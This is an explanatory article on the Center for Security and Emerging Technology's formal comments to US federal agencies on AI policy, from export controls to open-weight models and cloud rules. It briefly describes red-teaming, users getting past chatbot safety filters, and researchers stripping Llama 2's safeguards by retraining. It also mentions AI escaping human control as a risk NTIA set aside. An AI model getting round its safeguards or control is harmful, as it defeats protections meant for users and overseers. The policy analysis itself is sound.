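# The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's formal comments to US federal agencies on AI policy

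## How agencies ask for advice on AI, and how CSET began to answer

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington. It opened in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, gave $55 million to found it, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Within two years of opening, CSET announced that a bigger grant from its main funder had raised the total to more than $100 million over five years. The centre studies the security implications of new technologies, and CSET (2023) lists its main fields as AI, advanced computing, cybersecurity and biotechnology. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET and became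 its interim executive director in September 2025, writes in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it quickly grew into the world's largest AI policy research organisation.

CSET publishes reports, data tools and briefings, and also responds when federal agencies ask for public comment. It publishes these responses under the label "Formal Response", beginning with *Comment on BIS Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019).

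### Requests, proposed rules and dockets

In a request for information (RFI), which some agencies call a request for comment, an agency publishes a notice with questions for the public before it acts. A proposed rule comes later and carries more weight. It is a draft regulation that the public may comment on before it becomes binding. For both, the agency opens a docket, a numbered public file that holds the notice and the comments on it.

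An agency's duty to commenters depends on which of these it has published. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on federal rulemaking, generally requires an agency to consider comments on a binding rule, and courts have held that it must answer the significant ones when it issues the final text. If the agency ignores a serious objection, a court may strike down the rule. An agency has no such duty when it publishes an RFI, and may quote a response, use it without credit or ignore it.

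For example, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2023) asked how companies might show that their AI systems are safe and lawful, it said it would rely partly on the comments to draft a report. Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), another commenter, pointed out that NTIA could only persuade through such a report, because it cannot impose binding rules. A notice from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2023) falls somewhere in between. OMB asked for views on a draft memorandum that would bind federal agencies in their own use of AI, but such a memorandum is an instruction within government, and OMB did not have to reply to the public.

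Most of CSET's filings on AI went to the Commerce Department, which includes NTIA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). NIST develops measurement methods and technical guidance but has no regulatory powers, while BIS runs export controls and writes binding rules. OMB and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) serve the President directly. OMB oversees how agencies spend and operate, and OSTP advises the White House on science.

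### The orders behind the consultations

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, prompted most of the consultations of that winter and the following year. It aimed to make the development and use of AI safe, secure and trustworthy, largely by giving agencies tasks with deadlines. OMB had to write requirements for the government's own AI, NIST had to produce guidance on testing, and NTIA had to report on models whose trained parameters anyone can download. The agencies needed outside expertise quickly. OMB published its notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, four days after the signing and accepted comments until 5 December, the day CSET filed its comment.

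President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On 23 January he signed a new order calling for an AI Action Plan, and the administration asked the public what the plan should contain. CSET (2025) sent recommendations in response. The White House published the plan in July 2025.

### Export controls: the filing of January 2019

CSET's earliest filing predates all of this. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. As the law firm Thompson Hine (2018) explained, the act set up a process for identifying "emerging" and "foundational" technologies whose export the government might then restrict. In November 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* asked how to identify them. It was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to gather views before it drafts a rule.

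Matheny (2019) replied for CSET on 10 January, about seven weeks before Georgetown announced the centre's launch. The letter divided the AI supply chain into parts and gave a different answer for each.

Matheny advised against controls on software, except for narrow controls on tools for censorship and mass surveillance. Software is easy to copy and steal, and no regulator could draw up a workable list of the algorithms, model parameters and datasets that count as "AI". A vague rule would lead careful researchers to share too little while others exploited the vagueness. It would also make American laboratories less attractive to foreign talent, and immigrants held more than half of the technology jobs in Silicon Valley.

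Matheny also opposed controls on AI chips because he thought they would push other countries to build their own. In the letter, he cited the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. After US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, China used a domestic design instead, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and the Chinese chip industry gained the money and the experience.

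Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, however, produced well over 90 percent of the equipment that makes the chips. A set of the latest lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, cost $120 million, and such tools are too large and fragile to smuggle easily. Controls on some of this equipment already existed and, according to Matheny, had not led buyers to develop substitutes.

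The letter's argument for controlling chipmaking equipment is better supported than its argument against controlling chips, which relies heavily on one supercomputer. In October 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, which matched half of the advice and contradicted the other half. This came almost four years after the letter, so it is weak evidence of whether the letter had any effect.

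CSET staff also criticised the 2018 notice outside the docket. CSET's Lorand Laskai told the press that its categories were "exceptionally broad". Such a remark may well reach officials, but it is not a formal comment to BIS.

### The National AI Testbed

In an earlier executive order, signed in February 2019, President Trump directed NIST to plan how federal agencies should take part in setting technical standards for AI. Technical standards are agreed documents that define terms, tests or procedures. NIST published an RFI with 18 topics on 1 May. At the end of the month, CSET (2019) responded on two of them: what standards AI needs and how the United States could lead in writing them.

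CSET called an AI system trustworthy if it "consistently works as intended across its prescribed domain of use". A system can fall short because someone attacks it, its designers gave it the wrong goal, or its operating conditions differ from its training data. In 2019 the field had no common measures for these problems, so developers could not tell whether they were spending too much or too little on caution, and governments had no shared vocabulary for regulation or treaties.

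CSET argued that research had to come before NIST started writing standards, because a standard is the last step of a long process. Researchers must first find out how a system might fail, how to measure the likelihood of failure, and how to check in the laboratory that failure is unlikely before anyone deploys the system. CSET suggested cataloguing current uses of AI, assessing the risks of each use, and then building metrics and benchmarks. A language model and a weapons platform would need different standards. CSET conceded that some areas might already be ready for standards, but nobody yet knew which ones.

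CSET proposed that this research take place on a National AI Testbed, a digital platform run by NIST with other agencies and the private sector. It would hold public and non-public datasets, code and testing environments. Researchers would use it to develop the science behind the standards, and universities, companies and government bodies could also test their models there. Its main attraction was that outsiders could work with government data too sensitive to hand out, because the data would stay on the platform.

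CSET also thought the Testbed could help laboratories share models that might be harmful if misused. OpenAI had recently declined to release its language model GPT-2 in full because of this concern. On the Testbed, a laboratory could give vetted researchers access to such a model, or limit what they could do with it, without publishing the code.

CSET favored NIST because it had access to federal data and long ties with industry, regularly coordinated other agencies, and already ran smaller testbeds, including one for manufacturing robots. CSET also wrote that the government's 2016 AI research strategy had "envisioned exactly this". That overstates the precedent, because the passage it quoted describes secured environments that individual agencies would set up, and one national platform is a larger undertaking. The submission gave no estimate of cost and relied on methods for computing on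 data without exposing it, such as homomorphic encryption, which CSET acknowledged needed more research. CSET counted the need for research as a benefit, since the Testbed would create demand for the methods, but it was equally a reason to expect delay.

NIST released a draft of its plan on 2 July 2019, and CSET (2019) commented on 19 July. It asked for the Testbed again, along with four other things:

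- a fuller account of how NIST would fund and coordinate basic research, with a call on other agencies to pay for some of it;
- more emphasis on international standard-setting, and either named venues or a process for choosing them;
- federal effort where industry would underinvest, above all in safety;
- a statement, in the passage on timing, that standards should specify results and leave the technical means open.

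The final *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), which NIST submitted on 9 August, lists testbeds among useful tools, as the draft had, but does not include a National AI Testbed. NIST also declined to name preferred venues, adding a sentence to explain that the plan "intentionally does not single out any individual SDO" (standards development organisation).

### Cited, changed, agrees

Agencies rarely explain what they did with a response to an RFI, so evidence of its influence has to come from comparing texts. There are three grades of such evidence, and the 2019 plan provides an example of each.

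*Cited* means that the agency names the comment. NIST printed a long passage on the value of standards from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and cited the think tank's RFI response in a footnote. The plan's main text does not cite CSET this way.

*Changed* means that the final text differs from the draft in the way a commenter asked for. The draft of NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) named two areas of consensus on ethics. Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) jointly asked for a third, that standards should help AI systems function in a "robust, secure and safe way", and the final plan includes it in almost the same words. This doesn't prove that their comment caused the change, because the three organisations noted that the point came from principles the US government had already endorsed and that other respondents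 had made it too.

A weaker example involves CSET, which had asked for a clearer NIST role in research. The draft suggested the National Science Foundation and research funding agencies as leads for the research underlying standards, and the final version added the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent. That partly meets CSET's request, though NIST still did not explain how it would pay for the work.

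*Agrees* means only that the final text matches what a commenter wanted. In the plan, NIST prefers performance-based standards, as CSET did, but it had already stated that preference in the draft. CSET had asked NIST to add the preference to the passage on timing, and NIST did not.

An agency's agreement with a comment is weak evidence that the comment influenced it, because so many people comment. More than 40 organisations responded to the 2019 draft, according to a NIST release reprinted by ComplexDiscovery. The Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023) reported that NTIA's accountability request drew roughly 1,447 comments. With that many comments, almost any recommendation will come from at least one commenter, and usually several. Agencies and think tanks also read the same research and may reach the same view independently.

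### The AI Risk Management Framework and the later filings

In 2021 NIST asked what should go into its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. CSET (2021) returned NIST's comment form with suggestions that were more practical and cheaper to adopt than the Testbed.

Two of CSET's suggestions concerned keeping the framework current. CSET wanted it to include a method for regular updates from the start, observing that a framework written five years earlier would have missed the advances in language processing since 2017. It also warned NIST against assuming that every AI system has one narrow use. Researchers at Stanford had just coined the term "foundation model" for a model on which others build many different products. CSET wrote that some risks depend on the product while others come from the underlying model, and that the framework had to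 accommodate both.

CSET also asked for standard templates for reporting AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. The best existing collection, the Partnership on AI's incident database, relied on public information, such as press reports, that often did not reveal the cause. A common form would let developers share what they knew. In answer to a question about regulation, CSET also suggested that NIST consider the infrastructure for a reporting system, which could be voluntary or accompany a legal duty to report, as in aviation.

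Among its smaller suggestions, CSET asked NIST to add "specification" to its list of trustworthy characteristics, meaning that a system's stated objective captures what its operator wants. For example, a social media algorithm that keeps users on the site by promoting radicalising content meets its objective but fails on specification. CSET also recommended limiting how much information the framework would demand and adding a one-page summary, since its own usability tests of systems for classifying AI had shown that people cope better with one.

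NIST published the framework in January 2023. It provides for regular review, including a formal review no later than 2028, which is consistent with CSET's request on updating. It does not list specification among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and it does not include a standard form for reporting incidents. CSET returned to incident reporting after Executive Order 14110 led agencies to issue many more requests for comment.

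The filings since then have also covered topics beyond AI. CSET answered a 2025 request on high-skilled immigration and, in its *Response to 90 FR 54412* (2025), advised OSTP on the American scientific enterprise as a whole.

| Date | Agency | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2019 | BIS | Export controls on emerging technologies |
| 31 May 2019 | NIST | Standards for trustworthy AI |
| 19 July 2019 | NIST | Draft plan for federal engagement in AI standards |
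| 2021 | NIST | AI Risk Management Framework |
| 5 December 2023 | OMB | Draft memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI |
| 2024 | NIST | NIST's tasks under Executive Order 14110 |
| 2024 | NTIA | Open-weight models |
| 2024 | BIS | Cloud computing |
| 2024 | Commerce Department | Public data for AI |
| March 2025 | OSTP, through the National Science Foundation | AI Action Plan |
| 2025 | Trump administration | High-skilled immigration |
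| 19 December 2025 | OSTP | The American scientific enterprise |

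## Advice to OMB and NIST on testing, incident reporting and standards

The first consultation under Executive Order 14110 concerned the government's own use of AI. On 1 November 2023 OMB, then under Shalanda Young, published a draft memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2023), and CSET responded five weeks later. The draft proposed that every agency appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices for "safety-impacting" AI, which could endanger such things as human life or critical infrastructure, and "rights-impacting" AI, which feeds into decisions about people, for example on bail, asylum or benefits. Agencies using rights-impacting AI would have extra duties, such as consulting the groups it affects. The draft listed uses that agencies had to presume were safety-impacting or rights-impacting, and gave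 agencies until 1 August 2024 to comply or stop using the AI.

### The filing to OMB

Baker, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), who prepared CSET's response, thought the chief AI officers would have too much to do and too little power, since they would have to coordinate an agency's AI, promote it and manage its risks without clear authority over budgets. CSET asked OMB to bar officers at the larger agencies from holding a second major post, such as chief information officer, and to include them in reviews of technology spending. It also urged OMB to "strongly consider" letting the officers approve new AI investments, so that they would be involved in projects from the start.

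CSET found the draft's lists of safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI fairly comprehensive and proposed a few changes. The draft treated AI used to protect elections as safety-impacting. CSET wanted it on the rights list, because agencies would then have to test it with users and seek public comment. CSET also suggested adding gunshot detection, migration forecasting and real-time scheduling of workers to the rights list, and critical digital infrastructure, such as emergency broadcasting, to the safety list.

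The draft directed agencies to monitor their AI after deployment but set up no procedure for recording what went wrong. CSET asked for a mandatory procedure in which staff who work directly with a system would report incidents, including near misses, and the agency would investigate the causes and apply the lessons elsewhere.

CSET also wanted agencies to decide before deployment what would make them suspend a system or shut it down. Under the draft, an agency had to stop using an AI system if it could not reduce the system's risks to "an acceptable level". That left the agency to judge what was acceptable after problems had started, when it may depend on the system and have reasons to keep it running.

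In its last group of requests, CSET asked agencies to document how they had collected and prepared their data, what was missing from it, and what they had assumed about it. For example, anyone who uses healthcare spending to measure need in a model is assuming that everyone seeks care at the same rate.

### What OMB changed

OMB issued the final version on 28 March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10, Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

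| CSET's request | Draft, November 2023 | Final memo, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No second major post for chief AI officers at larger agencies | AI must be the officer's "primary role", but an existing official may take the post | AI need only be "a primary role" |
| Power to approve AI investments | Officer advises on resources | Officer also recommends priorities for investment |
| Gunshot detection on the rights list | Absent | Present |
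| Migration forecasting on the rights list | Absent | Present, for the movements of individuals |
| Worker scheduling on the rights list | Absent | Absent |
| Elections on the rights list | On the safety list | On the safety list |
| Critical digital infrastructure on the safety list | Absent as a category | Absent as a category |
| Records of data collection, preparation and gaps | Records of origin, quality and breadth | Records of all three as well |
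| Records of assumptions about the data | Absent | Absent |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Absent | Absent, but a council of agencies shares advice on responding to incidents |
| Shutdown criteria before deployment | Absent | Absent, but AI needs a fail-safe where people cannot step in at once |

The changes to the text on gunshot detection, migration forecasting and the data records most clearly matched what CSET had asked for. The text on the chief AI officer's other duties changed in the opposite direction.

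OMB also explained its decisions in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which covers 208 submissions without naming the commenters, so none of CSET's requests is graded *cited*. Two passages come close to CSET's wording. One mentions a proposal to list AI that predicts "the location of a crime", which is how CSET had described gunshot detection. The other mentions a request that agencies concentrate on requirements and mission areas instead of the "AI hype cycle", and CSET had headed one of its recommendations "Focus Agencies on Requirements, Not Hype". OMB staff may well have been referring to CSET's filing, though another commenter could have used similar words.

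Other organisations made similar requests. *Priorities for Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Agency Use* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, collects requests from several organisations. CDT and the Center for American Progress had asked OMB to cover uses of AI in the immigration system, and others had proposed further additions to the lists.

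OMB explained some of its refusals. It declined to restrict who could serve as chief AI officer because agencies differ so much in size, mission and budget. It added a use to the lists only if a federal agency was likely to undertake it, it was concrete enough to manage, and the draft did not already cover it. Gunshot detection fits those criteria better than a category as broad as critical digital infrastructure.

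Commenters disagreed about the requirement to document training data. Some said this was infeasible for models trained on very large datasets and could expose a supplier's trade secrets. OMB kept the requirement because flawed training data affects how a system later performs, but an agency that cannot get the data may rely on a sufficiently detailed description from the supplier. OMB also moved the compliance deadline to 1 December 2024. CSET had called the timetable aggressive but had asked for help with contracts, not a delay.

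In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for slow adoption of AI. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, agencies must still appoint a chief AI officer, write an AI strategy and manage the risks of "high-impact" AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* says the new memo has similar elements but gives each agency more discretion. The parts that survived were already in the 2023 draft, so they owe little to CSET.

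### Red-teaming whole systems

NIST's request of December 2023 was broader. NIST (2023) asked for "specific and actionable" information on a generative AI companion to its risk framework (generative AI produces text, images or other content), on testing, on synthetic content such as deepfakes, and on a plan for promoting AI standards abroad. CSET (2024) dated its reply 2 February, the deadline, though NIST recorded it under 31 January in a list of about 240 comments. The reply did not address synthetic content. According to CSET's website, it drew on six of the centre's publications.

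Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave. With chatbots, this often means typing prompts to see whether the model will produce something it shouldn't. CSET argued that such tests miss risks that arise only when a model is part of a larger system. A model that is harmless by itself may leak sensitive records once someone connects it to a database, or a user may find a way around the filter that screens its answers. CSET therefore recommended testing the model, the surrounding system, how people interact with it, and the setting where it operates. It gave priority to systems and their deployment, especially in government, because researchers knew least about the weaknesses there.

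CSET also divided red-teaming into three forms, according to who controls the test:

- the developer's own employees design it and carry it out;
- the developer's employees design and direct it, and outside experts carry it out;
- an independent organisation designs, runs and oversees it, while the developer only provides access.

CSET recommended all three forms for foundation models, the most advanced models and safety-critical AI. It did not explain why one form would not be enough, but presumably the reason is that a developer's employees know the system best but work for a company that wants to release it, while an independent team is free of that pressure but starts with less knowledge.

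The right testers also depend on the risk. For nuclear, chemical or biological hazards, CSET suggested including specialists, who can judge whether a model's output reveals anything significant. Some of that knowledge is classified, so the government would have to take part. For discriminatory output, CSET suggested including people from the communities that it might harm, but conceded that training them could take a lot of work. NIST had asked whether small organisations could afford red-teaming, but CSET did not estimate the cost in its filing.

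*Federal AI Action*, a response from the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, proposed a different division of the field. It would keep "red-teaming" for security, privacy and intellectual property, and call checks on a model's safety and outputs "AI testing", so that people with the right training do each job. But CSET's examples show that when an attacker gets past a safety filter, the security failure and the harmful output are one event, and two separate teams could each miss it.

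### Harm, incidents and severity

Reporting AI incidents requires a definition of what counts as one. CSET defined AI harm by four components: an entity, such as a person or organisation; harm or potential harm to that entity; an AI system; and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The harm may be accidental or intentional, and the AI system may itself be harmed, for example when someone tampers with it. CSET distinguished harm that has happened from harm that might happen, so that analysts can count the first and still study the second.

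The direct link is the hardest component to apply. If a caseworker refuses a claim after reading a faulty AI summary, both the summary and the caseworker contributed to the refusal. The filing includes no test for whether such a link is direct enough, and many government uses of AI inform a human's decision in this way.

For collecting reports, CSET described three regimes and thought that the United States would probably need all of them:

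| Regime | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory: the law requires a report with set contents | Consistent reports | Heavy paperwork, and slow to adapt to new kinds of incident |
| Voluntary: organisations choose whether to report, often with guidance | Flexible and cheaper | Companies may leave out what they would rather not disclose |
| Citizen: outside watchdogs collect cases | Quick to start, and likely to catch new harms | The least consistent reports |

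CSET proposed limiting the burden by requiring reports only of serious or novel errors. Developers and the organisations that use their systems would track the rest internally. This was firmer than its 2021 advice on the risk framework, which left open whether reporting should be voluntary.

CSET argued that the severity of an error should reflect the number of people exposed to it as well as the intensity of the harm. Suppose an AI system underpays 400,000 households by $5 a month for 18 months before anyone notices. Each household loses $90. By intensity alone, the error ranks far below a false fraud finding that costs one family $20,000, and it might never reach a regulator. But the households lose $36 million in total, so the underpayment can also qualify as serious if exposure counts.

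The rule does not specify how many small losses equal one large one. CSET was testing four factors on cases in the AI Incident Database: scale, scope, disproportionality and duration. The technology policy group Special Competitive Studies Project and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory had proposed them. Early results suggested that the factors worked, but that their ranges differed by type of harm, so a severity level for lost money could not easily be compared with one for physical injury. A regulator would therefore need a separate threshold for each type.

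NIST published its companion resource, the generative AI profile, in July 2024. The profile treats incident disclosure as one of its main topics and notes that no formal channel for reporting AI incidents existed. It also sorts red-teaming by who takes part (the public, experts, a mixture of the two, or people working with AI), whereas CSET had sorted it by who controls the test. The shared topics show at most that NIST and CSET agreed, not that CSET influenced NIST, because NIST had included both topics in its request before CSET replied.

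### Standards, testbeds and a blacklist

CSET returned to its 2019 proposal for testbeds. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had since authorised NIST to create them for trustworthy AI. CSET suggested running them like regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, but with voluntary standards in place of regulations. Developers could check with experts whether their systems met a standard, and NIST could see how hard companies found it to comply and whether changes in the technology had made the standard outdated.

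Several smaller proposals aimed to keep standards usable and current. NIST would open an online portal where companies could report technical advances that its framework did not yet cover. Professional bodies such as the Association for Computing Machinery would protect whistleblowers, gather anonymous reports of risks, and help small firms pay for paywalled standards. An independent research centre would study how to use accreditation bodies so that different assessors apply a standard in the same way.

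CSET proposed an international AI body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Three times a year, the task force names countries that enforce its standards weakly. It monitors countries on its "grey list" more closely, and its members apply stricter checks and sometimes countermeasures to those on its "black list". CSET wanted similar lists for AI, covering companies as well as countries. The black list would be for those that had a documented history of unsafe behaviour and resisted change.

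The lack of agreed rules for AI in early 2024 weakens the comparison. The task force can name offenders because its members have agreed on what banks and governments must do, and a listing has financial consequences. AI had no comparable set of rules, and CSET itself wrote that the risks of AI systems were "still being understood". CSET suggests starting discussions through the G7 group of large economies, but does not say who would judge a company's conduct or what consequences a listing would have.

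Critics of the executive order objected to much milder measures than these. American Action Forum reported that Republican lawmakers and technology industry groups thought the order centralised power over AI and could harm investment and innovation. The forum itself wanted NIST to keep its guidance flexible, revise it often, and build on methods that companies already used.

CSET's preference for voluntary standards comes closest to answering this objection, and the testbeds, the portal and the help for small firms would all make compliance easier. But this is only a partial answer, because mandatory incident reports and a blacklist would still impose costs. CSET acknowledged the administrative burden of the reports but did not estimate it.

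### Chemical and biological models

The third filing also considered what a test can show, this time for AI used in chemistry and biology. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, had asked how developers should assess such AI. Batalis and Venkatram (2024) answered for CSET on 3 December in *RFI Response*. The request covered tools as different as chatbots, specialised programs that help design biological molecules, and automated platforms that run laboratory experiments.

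Batalis and Venkatram distinguished two questions that evaluators often treat as one. One is whether a model can do a task, which evaluators usually test with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions. A high score can mislead because the model may have seen the questions in training, and because answering them correctly does not prove that it can apply the knowledge.

The other question is whether the model would help someone do harm. Researchers can test this with an uplift study, which compares participants who have access to the model with participants who don't. However, Batalis and Venkatram cited a study by RAND, a research organisation, in which differences in the participants' expertise probably mattered more than access to a language model. RAND published the study in January 2024, so it is weak evidence about today's much stronger models, but it is still difficult to separate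 a model's contribution from its user's.

They also warned against relying on tests that check for harmful outputs. In biology, the same ability can often be used to make a medicine or a toxin, so almost any capable model could produce something harmful. A model that passes the test isn't necessarily safe either, since it may just be bad at biology. To learn anything about risk, an evaluator also has to know how well the model performs on harmless tasks.

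The same overlap led CSET to oppose broad limits on biological data. Most data that could be misused also has legitimate uses, such as tracking disease or screening medicines for side effects, and removing it would make models worse at the research they are meant for. Batalis and Venkatram accepted that the government might be able to define a small, especially risky subset, but they thought any broader line would be "subjective and imprecise". They preferred that NIST improve the data by setting standards for how researchers record, store and protect it. They also cited China's national strategy for collecting biological data as competition.

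This is a good case against sweeping restrictions, but it doesn't rule out narrow ones. If a small subset poses most of the danger, restricting it would do little harm to research, and the filing does not discuss that option in detail.

CSET raised biosecurity and incident reporting again in its March 2025 advice on the AI Action Plan. That June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its work still covered biological and chemical risks, alongside cybersecurity, and it became the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on performance, cost and security.

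## Advice to the Commerce Department on open-weight models, cloud computing and public data

In February 2024, about three weeks after CSET's broader reply to NIST, NTIA asked for public comment on open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Executive Order 14110 had called for the consultation, which concerned "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. NTIA set a deadline of 27 March 2024 and counted 332 written comments.

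In July, the consultation led to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). After a developer releases a model's weights, it can't take them back, because users can pass copies on. It also can't see what people do with the model or cut off those who misuse it. Users can retrain the model on new data and run it on their own machines, so a hospital could adapt one without sending patient records to anybody. But retraining can strip out a model's safeguards. NTIA cited researchers who did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

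The benefits come from the same freedom. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, which few universities or small companies could afford. Published weights let them study and build on a large model without training their own.

### What NTIA quoted from CSET

NTIA quoted CSET's comment in five of its report's endnotes.

| Subject | CSET's point |
|---|---|
| How soon open models match closed ones | The best way to find out may be to ask developers about their models' performance and release plans, but they may not want to answer and may not have to |
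| Competition | Downloadable weights may make the industry less concentrated, because the original developer no longer controls access |
| Research | Newcomers may lack the data to adapt an open model, or the computing power to experiment with it at scale |
| Biological design tools | Most are open models from academic laboratories, many of which lack the time, money and infrastructure to run a controlled access service |
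| Outside scrutiny | Some open models come with far more detailed documentation than others, which affects how well outsiders can evaluate them |

The comment ran to at least 16 pages, so these passages give only part of CSET's position. They don't show whether CSET wanted the government to restrict open models, though CSET supported open models in its 2025 advice on the AI Action Plan.

A general ban on publishing model weights would be hardest on academic biology. One alternative to publishing weights is to keep the model on the developer's computers and let users send it requests over the internet. A large company can do this easily, but a university laboratory that builds biological design tools, which help scientists design molecules or organisms, would have to set up the service and maintain it for years. Many of these tools are also too small to count as dual-use foundation models,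 which the order defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters. Evo, a model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, has about 7 billion.

Other commenters estimated how long open models take to catch up. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI said six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the gap was closing because an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, Withers (2024) thought rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the delay. Meta said nobody could give a general estimate.

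CSET's suggestion would add information about what companies plan to release next, which these estimates can't get from past test scores. But CSET recognised that companies have commercial reasons to keep those plans private.

### NTIA's decision to monitor

NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds of concern, and act if a model crossed them.

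NTIA's test was marginal risk, the risk that a new open model adds to what already exists. The risk had to exceed that of a similar closed model, that of other technologies such as search engines, and that of open models already in circulation. For example, a chatbot that gives instructions for making a poison adds little risk if a search engine turns up the same instructions.

An appendix illustrates how officials might decide whether to impose restrictions. They would ask how much training someone needs to build a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If a person with a specialised master's degree could do it with unregulated supplies from a specialist shop, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and heavily regulated supplies, the government could choose not to act. NTIA offered this as a template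 and left the actual thresholds to experts.

The plan's weakness is timing. NTIA acknowledged that evidence of a danger might appear only after a developer had released the model, when restricting it would achieve little. It therefore wanted the government to watch closed models for early warning and to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. If the runway is eight months, officials have that long to notice the ability, agree that it is dangerous and put a restriction in place, and most regulations take longer.

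CSET's advice on estimating the delay is directly relevant to the runway, but NTIA suggested measuring it differently, for example by comparing open and closed models on complex tasks over time. NTIA also recommended encouraging, and where appropriate requiring, audits and disclosures by developers, which could help address CSET's concern that companies don't have to answer. However, NTIA supported this recommendation with its own earlier report on AI accountability, not with CSET's comment.

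The endnotes put this filing in *cited*, the strongest grade of evidence. They prove that NTIA staff read the comment and found it useful on particular points, but not that it shaped the conclusion. Two of the five passages call for more research, which fits a decision to wait for better evidence, but many other commenters also stressed how little anyone knew. NTIA did not publish a draft to compare with the final text.

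There is a stronger case that Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, influenced NTIA. Its comment asked NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk relative to closed models and "preexisting technologies like search engines". NTIA quoted that sentence, adopted a very similar definition and based its analysis on it. But more than a dozen other commenters also recommended looking at marginal risk, and CSET is not among those NTIA listed.

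Other organisations took firmer positions than those in the CSET passages. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available and improving forecasts of when such models might arrive. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) opposed any restrictions, comparing them to past attempts to control encryption and arguing that they would slow innovation and reduce competition without removing the risk. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security came closest to NTIA's eventual answer. It wanted the government to prepare export controls on open models in case biological risks grew, but did not ask for them immediately.

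NTIA also cited CSET research from outside the docket. One article reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, were mostly too unreliable for real-life use. NTIA quoted it to explain why the report would not discuss in depth the risk of AI escaping human control. This quotation arguably mattered more than anything NTIA took from the formal comment, because it helped NTIA set aside a whole category of risk. The article assessed the agents of early 2024, which today's agents have far surpassed.

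### The proposed rule for cloud providers

On 29 January 2024, BIS proposed a rule for American infrastructure-as-a-service providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. BIS would have to respond to significant comments if it issued a final rule.

Under the rule, providers would have to verify the identities of their foreign customers and collect details such as names, addresses, sources of payment and the IP addresses they logged in from. They would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

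Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024) responded for CSET on 29 April. They supported customer identification as a first step and asked BIS to delay the reporting requirement until allies had adopted matching rules.

BIS had explained that hackers rent American servers under weak registration rules, use them to steal data or attack infrastructure, and are then hard to trace. Feldgoise and Dohmen argued that collecting customers' identities could deter some hackers and help investigators find others. They wanted BIS to refine the identification requirement with the industry to keep costs down, and to build an online portal for the providers' filings. BIS could later adapt the portal to receive reports on AI models.

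By contrast, BIS had not explained how requiring reports on the training of large models would prevent attacks. An attacker doesn't have to train a model. Feldgoise and Dohmen pointed out that criminals had recently used Llama 2, which Meta had already trained and released. They suggested that BIS might do better to look for dangerous uses of models on cloud platforms, if that was technically possible. This would catch some attackers whom training reports would miss, but it would also require monitoring much more of what ordinary customers do, a drawback the comment does not discuss. It would also miss anyone running an open model on their own computer.

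CSET also considered the definition of a reportable model too broad. It covered large models with "potential capabilities" that someone could use in a cyberattack. CSET judged that any model able to write computer code has such capabilities, and most recent language models can. Size would therefore determine almost entirely which models had to be reported, and BIS had not yet defined "large".

Feldgoise and Dohmen's main objection was that the proposal might drive customers away from American cloud providers. BIS could regulate only American providers, and the proposal did not cover their foreign subsidiaries. A foreign developer that didn't want its work reported to the US government could rent computers elsewhere. American companies would then lose business, and the government would learn nothing about the model. Allies might also resent the reporting of their own companies' research.

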